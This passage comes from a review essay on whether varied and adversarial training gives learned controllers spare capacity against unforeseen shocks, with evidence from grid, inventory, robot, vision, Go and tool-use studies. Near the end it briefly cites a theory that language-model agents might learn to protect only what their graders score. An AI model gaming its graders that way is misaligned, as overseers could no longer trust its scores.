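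They measured preparedness by running the agents with no opponent. At every step they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and checked for overloads before the agent could respond. The preparedness score gives 95% of its weight to the two most dangerous cuts, so an agent with a single unprotected line loses most of the score. The table also shows the competition scores, where doing nothing scores 0 and finishing the scenario scores 80.

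| Agent | Attacks in its competition? | Score without attacks | Score with attacks | Preparedness before a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | Yes | 71 | 61 | Clearly the best |
| binbinchen | Yes | 64 | 52 | Close to the simple agent |
| lujixiang | Yes | 74 | 45 | Close to the simple agent |
| zenghsh3 | No | 58 | 19 | Slightly the worst |
| Simple agent | – | 26 | 11 | Well below the best |

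binbinchen kept most of its score under attack, yet it was hardly better prepared than an agent that only reconnects lines. Omnes and colleagues think that it and lujixiang relied on correcting problems after a cut, although they didn't test this. A competition score alone would have suggested that all three agents had learned to keep a reserve.

rl_agnet does seem to have kept one. For each of the ten lines, a cut was less likely to cause an overload than with the simple agent. But all the agents' preparedness tended to fall as demand for power rose, and in some high-demand scenarios none of them stayed prepared for long. The reserve was smallest when the grid was under the most strain.

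The attacks can't fully explain rl_agnet's reserve, because the other two agents from its competition faced the same opponent and didn't develop a clear reserve. Each team also used its own training method. zenghsh3 was less prepared than even the simple agent, as we would expect from an optimizer that never faced an attack, but one agent is weak evidence. Saving energy also doesn't guarantee spare capacity. lujixiang had the highest score without attacks because it managed energy losses well, but it failed one of the scenarios without attacks and lost far more than the other two when attacks began.

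### Training against a learned attacker

Pan and colleagues replaced the fixed opponent with one that learns. They started with the winner of the 2020 competition that had no attacks and ran it on a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines. The attacker was a second neural network whose reward was the negative of the agent's. It could disconnect one of about ten lines every 50 steps (about four hours).

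They then held the attacker fixed and trained the agent against it. For comparison, they trained other copies of the agent against random cuts, and against random cuts weighted toward lines carrying more power. The table shows the average number of steps before a blackout, up to a maximum of 864 (three days).

| Cuts in training | No attack | Random cuts | Weighted random cuts | Learned attacker |
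|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Weighted random | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned attacker | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned attacker helped in every test, including the tests with random cuts. Training on random cuts helped much less, even against random cuts. After that training, survival against the learned attacker fell from 46 steps to 24, though with so few runs this could be chance. A random cut typically causes no overload, so it gives the agent little to learn from, while the learned attacker concentrates on critical lines. The attacker stayed fixed, so the results don't show how the agent would do against a new attacker trained to exploit its remaining weaknesses.

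This agent may have kept spare line capacity, or it may only have rerouted power faster. Pan and colleagues credit its ability to "quickly respond and re-balance the grid" and illustrate this with a single attack. One step after the attacker cut the line between stations 9 and 10, the agent trained against the attacker had spread the load across other lines. With the original agent, another line was already overloaded by then, the grid became unstable within six steps, and a blackout followed soon after.

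This result could come from a fast response or from a better arrangement of the grid before the cut. Pan and colleagues did not report line loadings before the attacks, so nobody has measured slack in this experiment. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by simulating cuts before either agent can respond, as Omnes and colleagues did.

Performance without attacks doesn't settle the question either. The agent's reward rose from 41 to 56 on a scale where 0 means doing nothing and 100 means fully optimized operation, so becoming more robust didn't visibly hurt its performance. That would be surprising for a warehouse that kept a reserve, but on a grid, a more even load wastes less energy and leaves more room for rerouted power, so the agent could keep a reserve without performing worse. Or the attacks may have made training work better, as may have happened with Pinto and colleagues'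 simulated robots.

The choice of which lines the attacker could cut may have favored quick reactions. Pan and colleagues excluded any line whose loss caused an immediate blackout. An agent can't prevent such a blackout by reacting after the cut. If some arrangement of the grid could have survived the cut, the agent had to have the grid in that arrangement beforehand, and training never rewarded it for doing so.

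In their other tests, an agent's performance without attacks poorly predicted how well it withstood them. Without attacks, the competition winner lasted 790 steps and the third-place agent lasted 451. Against an attacker trained on the winner, the winner lasted 18 steps and the third-place agent lasted 98.

Pan and colleagues also attacked the agent that won the competition with daily attacks. It survived all 864 steps without attacks, 104 with random cuts, and only 7 against the learned attacker. It may be the same agent as rl_agnet, which scored highest under attack in Omnes and colleagues' comparison. If so, even the best-prepared agent of 2020 had little protection against an opponent that chose its targets well and could strike about six times as often.

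### Survival and margins in newer grid agents

Survival is still the usual way to judge grid agents. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, used it to evaluate agents that search through possible future moves, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. They concluded that pure reinforcement learning was not enough for reliable control, which also required some rules from grid engineering, a simple yes-or-no reward, and observations limited to line loadings.

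In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), an attacker cut power lines at random. With at most two cuts a day, policies trained on three rewards survived 97.7% of the steps, compared with 58.6% for a policy trained on one reward. With at most four cuts a day, the figures were 90.3% and 66.5%. Part of this gap comes from general skill, because the three-reward policies also survived longer with no cuts, at 94.8% against 82.7%. They were also selected for long survival. Chance seems to play a large role too, since the single-reward policy survived longer with four cuts a day than with two.

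A low overload count doesn't reliably show that an agent keeps a reserve. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested twelve variants of an agent on a small grid with an opponent. None completed an episode, and all survived less than 5% of the steps, yet overloads occurred in less than 1% of the steps. An agent whose grid collapses early has little time to accumulate overloads.

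Line margins, the unused share of each line's limit, come closer to measuring slack. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for grid agents, tracks them during training and finds that successful agents tend to maximize them. This suggests that learning to run a grid well can produce spare capacity, but it doesn't show that varied training does. Wide margins on most lines also don't guarantee that the grid could keep running if it lost its most important line.

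Some designs reward agents directly for keeping margins. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), the reward rises as line loadings fall further below their limits. Any spare capacity the agent keeps may therefore come from this reward rather than from varied training conditions. The agent takes no action until the most heavily loaded line passes a threshold, so it doesn't add to its margins while every line is below that threshold.

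Other designs add a check when the agent chooses an action. One of the agents in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) simulates each of its ten most promising actions with all lines working and with one line missing at a time. If every simulation with a missing line leads to an overload, the agent falls back on the action that gives the lowest loading with all lines working. The check leaves out one line whose loss always triggers a cascade within three steps. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) instead uses a neural network to predict the risk of overload after each action, which takes less computing time than simulating them all. An action with a low predicted risk may still leave the grid unable to withstand the loss of a line.

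Testing the N-1 rule can be difficult. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) simulated the loss of 20 heavily loaded lines and 20 large generators on a model of a 140-node grid. The program that calculates power flows found a solution for every generator loss but only one line loss. The paper attributes the 19 unsolved cases to the program rather than the controller. In each case, the grid may have had no stable state, or the program may have missed it, so those 19 tests provide no evidence about the controller's reserve.

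### Learned stock levels under variable demand

Reserves are easier to observe in a warehouse, because anyone can count the stock. Maggiar and colleagues trained one policy on 40,000 simulated products that differed in price, costs and variability of demand. For each product, the policy observed only the last 32 periods of demand. In the simplest version of the task, orders arrive immediately, and the best policy restocks to the level given by the newsvendor rule.

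The policy learned this rule without being given it. Its target stock levels were close to optimal for most products, with larger errors where demand was more erratic, and its average reward was within 0.5% of the optimum. This is clear evidence that training can produce a reserve of about the right size when holding one is profitable in the simulator.

When orders took two to seven periods to arrive, the learned policy earned more than either of two standard ordering rules, even though those rules used the true distribution of demand. Its lead over the better rule grew from 0.3% with a delay of two periods to 3.8% with a delay of seven.

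The same policy was unreliable at stock levels that were rare in its training. The best policy orders less when more stock is on hand or on the way. The learned policy sometimes broke this rule at these rare levels, even though Maggiar and colleagues had started training episodes from random levels to cover a wider range. A serious shock could put a shop in such a state, for example with empty shelves and several late deliveries about to arrive together. The policy might therefore hold a sensible reserve before the shock but order badly during the recovery.

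Temizöz, Imdahl and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Generalization in Inventory Management*, varied the problem itself. They trained a single policy on many randomly generated inventory problems with different costs, demand patterns and delivery times. In use, the policy works in two steps:

1. A separate program estimates the distributions of demand and delivery time from the data so far.
2. The policy receives these estimates as inputs and chooses an order, with no further training.

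With known distributions, the policy's costs were 1.7% to 7.4% lower than those of a standard ordering rule when demand was steady and delivery times were fixed, and 1.5% to 2.6% lower when delivery times were random. With unknown demand, its profit was lower than that of a stronger rule tuned with full knowledge of demand, by 2.5% after 200 periods and 0.8% after 5,000. These figures combine the effects of stock and shortages, so we can't tell from them whether the policy held a larger reserve or just timed its orders better.

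Training does little to make the policy hold extra stock in case the estimates are wrong, because the policy receives the true parameters of each problem, much as Kumar and colleagues' walking robot received the true friction in its first stage of training. The program also estimates the chance of each delivery time from how often it has occurred, so a delay that has never happened gets a probability of zero. A shop using this system could adjust its stock well for each product and still have no extra stock to cover a supplier's first long delay.

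Temizöz and colleagues recommend starting with provisional estimates that minimize the worst expected cost over the plausible range, then replacing them as data arrive. This hedges against initial uncertainty but not against later changes.

Running out of stock can also hide demand. If a shop sells all 50 units it has, its records show sales of 50 whether customers wanted 50 or 100. A program that treats sales as demand will order too little and may never detect the error. Temizöz and colleagues reduce this problem with a statistical method for data in which some values are known only as minimums.

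An objective can also directly discourage keeping a reserve. In *Reinforcement Learning Provides a Flexible Approach for Realistic Supply Chain Safety Stock*, Kosasih and Brintrup (2021) trained agents to keep as little safety stock as possible without running out, in a supply chain with a factory, a warehouse and a retailer. Any stock beyond what the simulated disruptions require is waste under that objective.

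### Leaner stock at Amazon and Alibaba

*Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial at Amazon that randomly assigned 10,000 real products to either a learned policy or the existing system for 26 weeks. The learned policy held about 12% less stock, give or take 6 percentage points, and the difference in revenue was too small to distinguish from zero.

Its simulator replayed historical demand and used random delivery times, but the simulated suppliers always shipped the full order. Madeka and colleagues warn that this could affect the comparison, because a policy that always buys more might do better when suppliers fall short. The later Amazon experiments support the warning, since the policy trained with partial deliveries held more stock than the existing system.

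*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a single policy that, by October 2025, was ordering all the products that Alibaba itself stocks for its Tmall shopping site, in over a million combinations of product and warehouse. The neural network sets a target for total stock, including deliveries on the way, and the system orders enough to reach it. Training penalizes the share of days that end with a product sold out and the average time stock sits in the warehouse.

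Alibaba measured the effect of a major rollout in April 2025 by simulating what its previous system would have done with the delivery times that actually occurred. The new policy held imported products for one day less on average and domestic products for two days less, or four days less for the best-selling ones. The share of days ending in a shortage didn't change noticeably. Alibaba estimates that the policy reduced its stock by 350 million yuan, or about 7%, and saves 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs.

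The missing stock may have been slack or waste. A better forecast can put stock where customers want it, so that a smaller total protects sales equally well. But if the removed stock protected against a rare shock, results from an ordinary month wouldn't show the lost protection. The saving in capital costs is small enough that one such shock could cancel years of it. If a shock came once in ten years and the thinner stock added 133 million yuan to the damage, it would cancel all ten years of savings.

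The training data make this a reasonable concern. Alibaba retrains the policy about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, which usually don't include the kind of demand surge that happens once in several years. Training never includes late deliveries, because the simulator gives each product a fixed delivery time, typically five or seven days. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may hold too little stock if real delivery times are highly random. They argue that the ease of training on a simple model has so far outweighed the benefits of a more realistic one.

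Their results support this for the delays that occurred in April 2025, but not for longer ones. Alibaba could test longer delays by using the same kind of simulation to delay every delivery by two weeks under the old and new policies, then comparing the stock on the day before the delay began and the shortages that followed. The study reports no such test, so it measures stock and shortages in ordinary operation but not how well the stock protects against a disruption.

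### More variable demand or a different pattern?

A policy can cope with larger swings in demand and still fail when demand starts to follow a different pattern. Leng, Long and colleagues (*Distributionally Robust Dynamic Inventory Control*, 2026) tested these two changes separately for a station where drivers of electric vehicles swap empty batteries for charged ones. The station can order charged batteries from a central depot or recharge some of the empty ones itself.

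They derived their policy mathematically instead of training it. It assumes that average demand in the next period will equal the latest demand, and is designed for the worst demand distribution with that average. They compared it with simpler policies, including one that treats the latest demand as a certain forecast. Two others fit a model to 48 past observations of demand, either linking each period's demand to the previous period's or treating all periods as independent. The table shows the average cost per period when test demand differs from past demand.

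| Test demand | Robust policy | Latest demand as forecast | Fitted model, linked periods | Fitted model, independent periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 872.9 | 877.3 | 891.2 | 908.6 |
| More dispersed | 892.5 | 897.5 | 909.3 | 933.1 |
| Much less dispersed | 818.7 | 812.3 | 841.1 | 840.7 |
| No link to the previous period | 869.8 | 876.4 | 876.4 | 848.9 |

The robust policy did best when demand became more dispersed. When the latest demand no longer helped to predict the next, the robust policy cost 2.5% more than the model that treated periods as independent. It was designed to handle any amount of spread around the latest demand, but it still used the latest demand as its starting point.

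Much of the robust policy's advantage seems to come from following recent demand rather than from hedging. The policy that treats the latest demand as a certain forecast does not hedge, yet it cost only about 0.5% more than the robust policy when demand stayed the same or became more dispersed. The fitted models cost 2% to 5% more in those tests.

Leng and colleagues also found that the robust policy, despite its low cost, didn't consistently serve a larger share of customers than the others. As the price of a battery from the depot rose from 50 to 90, its average order fell from about 10 batteries to 3, and the share of demand it met fell from 98% to 64%. The policy still cost less than all the fitted alternatives.

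The station's reserve also depended on how fast it could recharge batteries and which changes in demand it had to prepare for. When recharging was fast enough, the best policy ordered nothing from the depot until the final period, much as a shop with a fast, reliable express supplier needs no spare stock. When recharging was slower and average demand could rise but not fall, the best policy over a long enough planning period was to fill the station to capacity. When average demand could fall but not rise, filling it every time was never the best policy.

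## Which kinds of variability carry over to shocks nobody modeled?

Varied training helps against an unmodeled shock mainly when something in training had a similar effect on the system, even if the cause was different. In robot training, applying random forces can replace randomizing dozens of parameters, because a heavier body or a softer floor affects the robot much as an extra force would. Random forces do little against long delays or broken sensors, which affect the robot differently. In image recognition and the game of Go, protection has often been so narrow that it failed against disturbances a person would consider almost identical to those in training. Nearly all of this evidence consists of scores, so it is little help in judging whether the policies held reserves.

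### How to test for an unmodeled shock

Testing a trained parameter at a new value doesn't show how a policy handles shocks nobody modeled. A delivery delay longer than any in training is still only a larger version of a modeled shock, because the designer knew that deliveries could be late and the policy learned from late orders in training.

Benchmarks don't always test methods on disturbances that were absent from training. Gu and colleagues ran some tests with the disturbance present in both training and testing, and others with it present only in testing. When they added random noise to a simulated running robot's observations or actions, rewards fell especially fast if training had not included the noise. But they tested the methods designed for robustness only with disturbances that were also present in training, so those results show how well the methods learn under disturbance but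 not how well they handle disturbances they haven't seen.

Random noise is also a fairly mild test. In another of their experiments, a language model chose the errors in a simulated robot's observations. The robot's reward fell further than it did with uniform random noise of the same size.

A fair test of an unmodeled shock would have five steps:

1. List everything that varied in training, including the noise that the training algorithm adds to actions.
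2. Choose a shock that nothing on the list can produce, and note whether anything on the list has a similar effect.
3. Fix the training ranges before the test, so that its results can't influence them.
4. Train one policy without variation and another directly on the shock. The first shows whether the shock does any harm, and the second shows whether a policy could have survived it.
5. Record the score in ordinary conditions and the margin just before the shock, such as spare stock or unused motor torque.

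None of the experiments below takes all five steps, and almost none measures the margin. Newer benchmarks do separate the shocks more carefully. *RobustRLlib* (2026) has 44 test configurations that each isolate one kind of change, and a further set that includes combined changes.

Whether a test disturbance is new depends on how the policy was trained. Cha and colleagues tested their simulated humanoid with random masses, joint damping and other parameters. A policy trained on exactly these ranges succeeded in 94.1% of episodes. A policy trained only with random joint forces and delays, and never with a different mass or damping, succeeded in 99.7%. When they widened the test ranges by 10%, the success rates fell to 89.5% and 98.4%. For the first policy, the wider ranges only added more of a familiar kind of variation, but for the second, both tests measured transfer to a new kind of disturbance.

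### Random forces in place of detailed randomization

*Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) compared random forces with ordinary domain randomization on a real robot arm. Ordinary randomization varied between 31 and 67 parameters, depending on the task, and took several days to tune. The random-force method kept the simulator's parameters fixed and applied small forces, averaging zero, at every time step. It had only 7 to 13 ranges to set, which took a few hours.

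The arm had three tasks: reaching a point above a table, pushing a block to a target, and tilting a plate so that an object slid to a target. The table gives the results on the real arm for policies without memory, with 21 trials per policy for reaching and pushing and 7 for sliding.

| Training | Reaching success | Pushing success | Sliding success | Object fell off the plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
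| No variation | 19% | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| Randomized parameters | 62% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% | 57% |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delay | 71% | 38% | 0% | 14% |

Valassakis and colleagues cautiously concluded that random forces did no worse than detailed randomization. Part of the gap between the two methods probably came from differences in how hard their simulators were to learn in. On the pushing task, the policy trained with randomized parameters succeeded only 55% of the time even in simulation, compared with 100% for the one trained with random forces. Policies with memory mostly did worse, succeeding at most 38% of the time on any task. The six-to-eight-second episodes may have been too short for these policies to identify the conditions.

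In the sliding task, adding sensor noise and delay made the policy drop the object less often, but the policy never reached the target. This caution made it worse at the task, as also happened with some policies trained against strong adversaries.

In *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to a four-legged robot. They tried adding a random torque to each joint that changed at every control step, and one that stayed the same for a whole episode. They also tried a mixture in which half the simulated robots got each kind. For comparison, they trained a policy with extensive parameter randomization and a learned model of the motors.

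They then had the robots climb 50 random staircases in a different simulator. They varied the body's mass from 22 to 65 kg, pushed the body with up to 150 newtons for three seconds, and changed the floor's friction. The policies trained with random torques had been trained only with a 27 kg body, fixed friction and no pushes on the body.

Constant torques and the mixture did best among the random-torque methods. When the mass changed, their success rate was on average 53% better than with torques redrawn at every step. They often came close to the policy trained with extensive randomization and sometimes beat it. The gap between constant and redrawn torques grew when the robot carried an arm, which none of the policies had trained with.

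An early version of this experiment may have produced a hedge. Campanaro and colleagues also applied random forces to the robot's body, and even forces slightly above 5 newtons led it to hop on all four legs at once. The hopping withstood pushes on the body but wasted energy. The researchers considered it unsuitable for the real robot and stopped pushing the body in training. Nobody measured how much protection the hopping gave, so we can't tell whether it justified the energy it used.

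### Why a force can stand in for many errors

Suppose a simulator gives a cart a mass of 10 kg, but the real cart has a mass of 12 kg. A push of 12 newtons accelerates the real cart by 1 meter per second squared. The simulated cart would move the same way if the simulator added a backward force of 2 newtons to the push. In general, if the real mass exceeds the simulated mass by Δ and the real cart accelerates by a, the simulator must add a force of −Δa.

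Cha and colleagues extend this argument to a whole robot. Its simulated motion follows

Ma + h = τ + e.

Here M is the modeled mass of the robot's parts, a is the acceleration of its joints, h is the modeled effect of gravity, contact and motion, and τ is the torque from its motors. The last term, e, is the extra torque needed to make the simulated robot move like the real one. It accounts for errors in mass, friction, ground contact and motor strength.

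From this point of view, domain randomization draws e only from the errors that the simulator's formulas allow. If the real error isn't one of them, widening the parameter ranges won't include it. Cha and colleagues' random networks instead let e depend on the robot's position and speed in many ways. The same reasoning may explain why Pinto and colleagues' policies, which trained against an opponent that applied forces, also coped better with changes in mass and friction. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) tests adversarially trained policies on both forces and wrong masses for this reason.

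How long a force keeps pushing in one direction matters as well as its size. A steady force of 1 newton accelerates a 1 kg block to 1 meter per second in one second. If the simulator instead draws a new force between −1 and 1 newton a hundred times in that second, the pushes mostly cancel, and the block typically ends up moving at only about 0.06 meters per second. Extra weight keeps pulling in the same direction, so a constant torque resembles it much better than rapidly changing noise. This fits Campanaro and colleagues' results with heavier bodies.

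A spring in a joint pulls harder the further the joint moves. The output of a random network can also change with the joint's position, unlike constant torques or fresh noise. This may explain why the policy trained with random networks kept walking in the earlier test with springs, while the one trained with randomized parameters did not. A third policy, trained with a mixture of noise and constant torques, walked at 0.72 meters per second with normal joints but only 0.06 with the springs.

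Even the policy trained with random networks walked at less than half the commanded speed. The shock in this test may have been both different in kind from those in training and much larger. The springs had a stiffness of 250 newton-meters per radian, while the random torques in training never exceeded 50 newton-meters, so a spring's torque passed that limit once its joint had moved about 11 degrees.

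The robots were also tested on soft, rough ground with altered feet. All three policies trained with randomized parameters fell within six seconds. Two of the three trained with noise and constant torques fell later in the minute-long test, and all three trained with random networks kept walking. The random networks, the most flexible source of forces, carried over best in both tests.

### Errors that a force can't imitate

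A robot with a delay acts on old information. In principle, this is equivalent to adding a torque equal to the old command minus the new one. Unlike random forces, that torque depends on what the policy has just commanded, so Cha and colleagues randomized delays separately, up to 10 milliseconds, for all their policies.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *HiLo*, did something similar for a 55 kg humanoid, adding a delay by blending each new command with the previous one in random proportions. The weight of the robot's upper body makes its leg motors slow to respond, and they argue that random torques don't account for this. Campanaro and colleagues partly disagree, because random torques make a joint reach its target earlier or later, much as a varying delay would. Random torques may well be enough for small delays but not for large ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't settle this, because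 they never tested random torques without the added delay.

In those tests, the simple method of combining random torques and delays protected the humanoid only against moderate changes in mass, motor settings and outside forces, while detailed randomization protected it against larger ones. Stronger random torques would have made the policy more robust, but also jerkier and harder to transfer to the real robot.

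Pushing on a robot's joints in training also doesn't prepare the policy for a broken sensor. If a joint sensor freezes, the joint still moves normally, but the policy no longer receives its actual position. A push can't reproduce this, because the readings stay correct however hard the push is. The designer has to freeze or remove readings in the simulator, and the robot needs either slack, in the form of a second source of the same information, or a safe way to continue without that information.

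Training with random perturbations may not prepare a controller for the real world if the simulator is very inaccurate. *Sim-to-Real* (2018) trained controllers for a four-legged robot in a basic simulator, in the same simulator with random perturbations, and in an improved simulator with random perturbations. Only the controllers trained in the improved simulator performed about as well on the real robot as in simulation.

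By the same argument as for forces, a shop's policy could be trained to handle causes of stock loss the designer hasn't thought of. Tomorrow's stock equals today's stock plus deliveries minus sales, plus an error e. Theft, spoilage and short deliveries all change e, so a simulator that randomly removes stock would reward keeping a reserve against all of them, as long as shortages are costly enough. As with the robots, some of the simulated disturbances should last, because small independent losses mostly average out over a month, while a supplier's strike removes the expected delivery every day for weeks.

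A wrong stock count, the shop's equivalent of a broken sensor, doesn't change the actual stock, so random losses would not prepare the policy for it. The inventory experiments in earlier sections mostly varied named causes, such as demand and delivery times, so it is still unclear whether generic losses would work better.

### Varying a simulator that has no settings

Sometimes there are no parameters to randomize because the simulator is a neural network. It learns from recordings to predict what will happen after each action, and the policy then trains on the predictions. *Dropout's Dream Land* (Wellmer and Kwok, 2021) varied such a simulator by randomly switching off 10% of certain units at every step, so that each step followed slightly different rules.

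Varying the learned simulator's errors during training raised the policy's average score in the actual game from 388 to 610 for car racing, and from 849 to 933 for a game about dodging fireballs. The simulator's predictions had become less accurate, so accuracy can't explain the improvement. Wellmer and Kwok suggest that a policy trained in one learned simulator takes advantage of its errors, and that it can't rely on them if they keep changing.

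Not every kind of variation had this effect. Adding random noise to the racing simulator's predictions raised the score to 442 at best, and training in two separately learned simulators raised it only to 402. When the simulator had not learned to predict with units missing, switching off units left the policy driving about as badly as random, probably because the predictions no longer resembled the game. The best variation changed the simulator's errors while keeping the task recognizable, and was neither the most realistic nor the most extreme.

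These tests concern errors in a model of a known game. The game itself didn't change, so the tests don't show how the policies would handle a new kind of obstacle.

### When protection stays narrow

Image recognition provided some of the first clear evidence that protection against one disturbance may not carry over to another. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) trained networks on distorted pictures. The networks did better than people on the distortions they had trained on but very badly on others. For example, training with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, didn't protect them against uniform noise, which shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount.

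*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Some were artificial, such as added noise and simulated weather, and others were natural, such as new collections of ordinary photographs. Robustness to the artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to the natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse sets of pictures, which helped in several cases but left most of the loss in accuracy.

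*RoboPRO* (2026) reports that robot-arm policies that rely on cameras can do almost perfectly on standard tests and still get much worse when the camera angle, the lighting, the objects or the wording of an instruction changes modestly. The benchmark varies several aspects of the wording separately, because earlier tests combined them and couldn't show which one caused a failure.

Go is an even stricter test, because an attacker can look for whatever weakness remains after training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports three attempts to protect superhuman Go programs from known attacks: training the program on positions from the attacks, training it against a learning attacker over nine rounds, and changing the type of neural network. None of these defenses withstood newly trained attackers. After the nine rounds, the program usually beat all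 the earlier attackers, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power won 81% of its games at one search setting.

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one. To a human, they looked much the same and were about equally easy to defend against. This complicates the test for unmodeled shocks, because a trained network may respond completely differently to two shocks that its designer considers the same kind. Training a policy on one shock in a category therefore doesn't mean it can handle the rest.

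Some training does carry over. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trained a small language model to use software tools while varying what it observed and other parts of the task. Training never included runtime errors, in which a tool fails while running, but the variation still recovered 8.4 percentage points of the accuracy lost to such errors, or about 27% of the loss. The paper attributes this to the model retrying more persistently. Retrying is a reaction rather than a reserve like spare stock, but both carry over for a similar reason, which is that they can help whatever caused the problem.

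Protection was similarly narrow in the simulated circuits and forests described earlier.

### Does robustness require a causal model?

Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent that does well under a rich enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, however it was trained. A causal model describes which variables affect which others, and so what happens when something changes one of them. For example, an agent that knows only that port closures and late deliveries tend to occur together can't tell that closing the port delays deliveries and not the other way around.

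In the theorem's setting, an agent makes a decision whose payoff depends on several variables. A tester can intervene by fixing a variable, shifting it, or doing either with a chosen probability. The agent knows which intervention the tester has made and can adapt its policy to it. If the agent has zero regret under every such intervention, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal model of all the variables that affect the payoff. If its regret is at most a small amount δ, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error that shrinks in proportion to δ.

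A single decision by a shop shows how choices can reveal what an agent has learned. In the earlier example, where a reserve costs 1 and a supplier failure without one costs 50, the reserve is worth holding when the chance of failure is above 2%. The tester wants to find out what natural chance of failure, q, the agent's decisions reflect. The tester announces an intervention that will force the supplier to fail with probability r. The total chance of failure is then

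r + (1 − r)q.

The tester raises r until the agent starts holding the reserve. If this happens at r = 1.5%, the total chance must be 2%, so q is about 0.5%. The agent could only have switched at the right value of r if its policy somehow reflected the true value of q. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1, it may switch anywhere between a total chance of 1.8% and 2.2%, so the tester can determine q only to within about 0.2 percentage points. By intervening on different variables, the tester can also work out which affect which others.

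The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision must not affect the other variables that determine its payoff. Ordering newspapers for one day fits, because the order doesn't change demand. A shop whose leftover stock carries over to the next week doesn't fit, and neither does a walking robot.
- The best decision must differ between environments. If one policy were best everywhere, the agent could follow it without learning anything about causes.
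- The agent must do well under every intervention in the set, including mixtures of them, and must know which one has occurred.
- The result holds for almost all environments, leaving out exceptional ones in which probabilities and payoffs happen to cancel exactly.

The theorem describes what a robust agent must have learned, but it doesn't imply that varied training will produce such an agent. A robot that copes with every trained level of friction may have learned only how friction works. The theorem also doesn't cover a storeroom fire if fire isn't one of the variables the tester can change.

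The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep reserves. An agent with a perfect causal model knows when a reserve is worth its cost, and it may never be. In the example, the supplier naturally fails 0.5% of the time, so the agent holds no reserve until the tester intervenes. It can wait because it learns about the intervention before it decides. As with memory, better information can reduce slack. In contrast, a shop that always keeps a month of stock could survive many supply failures without understanding any of them, although it would have high regret in ordinary years.

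### Comparing the evidence

The table compares tests on disturbances that were absent from training. It leaves out the power-grid agents that trained against a learned attacker, because their training and tests used the same kind of shock, a disconnected line. "Tolerance" means the study varied the size of the shock to see how large a shock the policy could withstand, but didn't measure a reserve beforehand.

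| Study | Variation in training | Test | Did protection carry over? | Margin measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valassakis and colleagues | Random forces at every step | Real robot arm | Yes, on two of three tasks | No |
| Campanaro and colleagues | Constant random torques | Heavier body, pushes, changed friction | Yes, often about as well as with detailed randomization | Tolerance only |
| Cha and colleagues | Randomized parameters | Springs in the joints | No | No |
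| Cha and colleagues | Forces from random networks | Springs in the joints | Partly, at 45% of the commanded speed | No |
| Xie and colleagues | Randomized mass, inertia, motors and delay | Sideways pushes | No, average tolerance fell | Tolerance only |
| Akkaya and colleagues | Wide automatic randomization | Rubber glove, tied fingers, blanket | Unclear, no success rates | No |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Several learned opponents | Mixed friction | Yes on two robots, little on a third | No |
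| Wellmer and Kwok | Random changes to a learned simulator | The actual game | Partly | No |
| Geirhos and colleagues | One image distortion | Other distortions | Mostly no | Not applicable |
| Taori and colleagues | Mostly artificial image changes | Natural changes | Often little or none | Not applicable |
| Tseng and colleagues | Known Go attacks | Newly trained attackers | No | No |
| *AgentRobustBench* | Varied tool-use tasks | Runtime errors | Partly, 27% of the loss recovered | No |
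| Parter and colleagues | Changing goals with shared parts | Random new goals | No | Coupling between modules |
| Leng and colleagues | None, designed for any spread of demand | Demand unrelated to the previous period | Partly, cost 2.5% above the best policy | No |

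## Does varied training teach language-model agents to keep reserves?

Language models can run a simulated shop from a written description, and many hold spare stock. The amount is often far from optimal, and there is little evidence that more varied training brings it closer. According to one recent theory, varied training could instead teach models to protect only what their graders score.

### Varying the task instead of the physics

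A language model first learns to predict text, which includes plenty of advice on managing inventory. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train it as an agent that completes tasks with software tools. Each training environment has a written task, a set of tools and a grader, which may be a program or another language model. A typical round works as follows:

1. The model receives a task, such as fixing a bug or finding a fact online.
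2. It makes several separate attempts, each a series of messages and commands.
3. The grader scores every attempt.
4. Training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely.
5. The next round draws different tasks, often with different tools and graders.

Domain randomization changes numbers such as friction or delay but keeps the task and the reward the same. Varied training for language-model agents changes the task and the scoring rule too. The model can also read which task it has and look back at earlier events in the episode, so this kind of variety gives it a weaker incentive to hedge. Even a thousand programming tasks wouldn't penalize it for running out of stock. To learn to keep reserves, the model would need environments where something runs out or breaks without warning, and the habit would have to carry over from one resource to another, such as from disk space to stock.

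Some skills do carry over, such as the persistent retrying in *AgentRobustBench*. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, quoted by thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the model controls robots better, even on tasks it had never explicitly trained on. But the announcement doesn't separate the effect of varied training from other changes between models, and outsiders can rarely do so either. In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) say they can't explain why models treat risk differently because too little information about training is public.

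### How much stock do the models hold?

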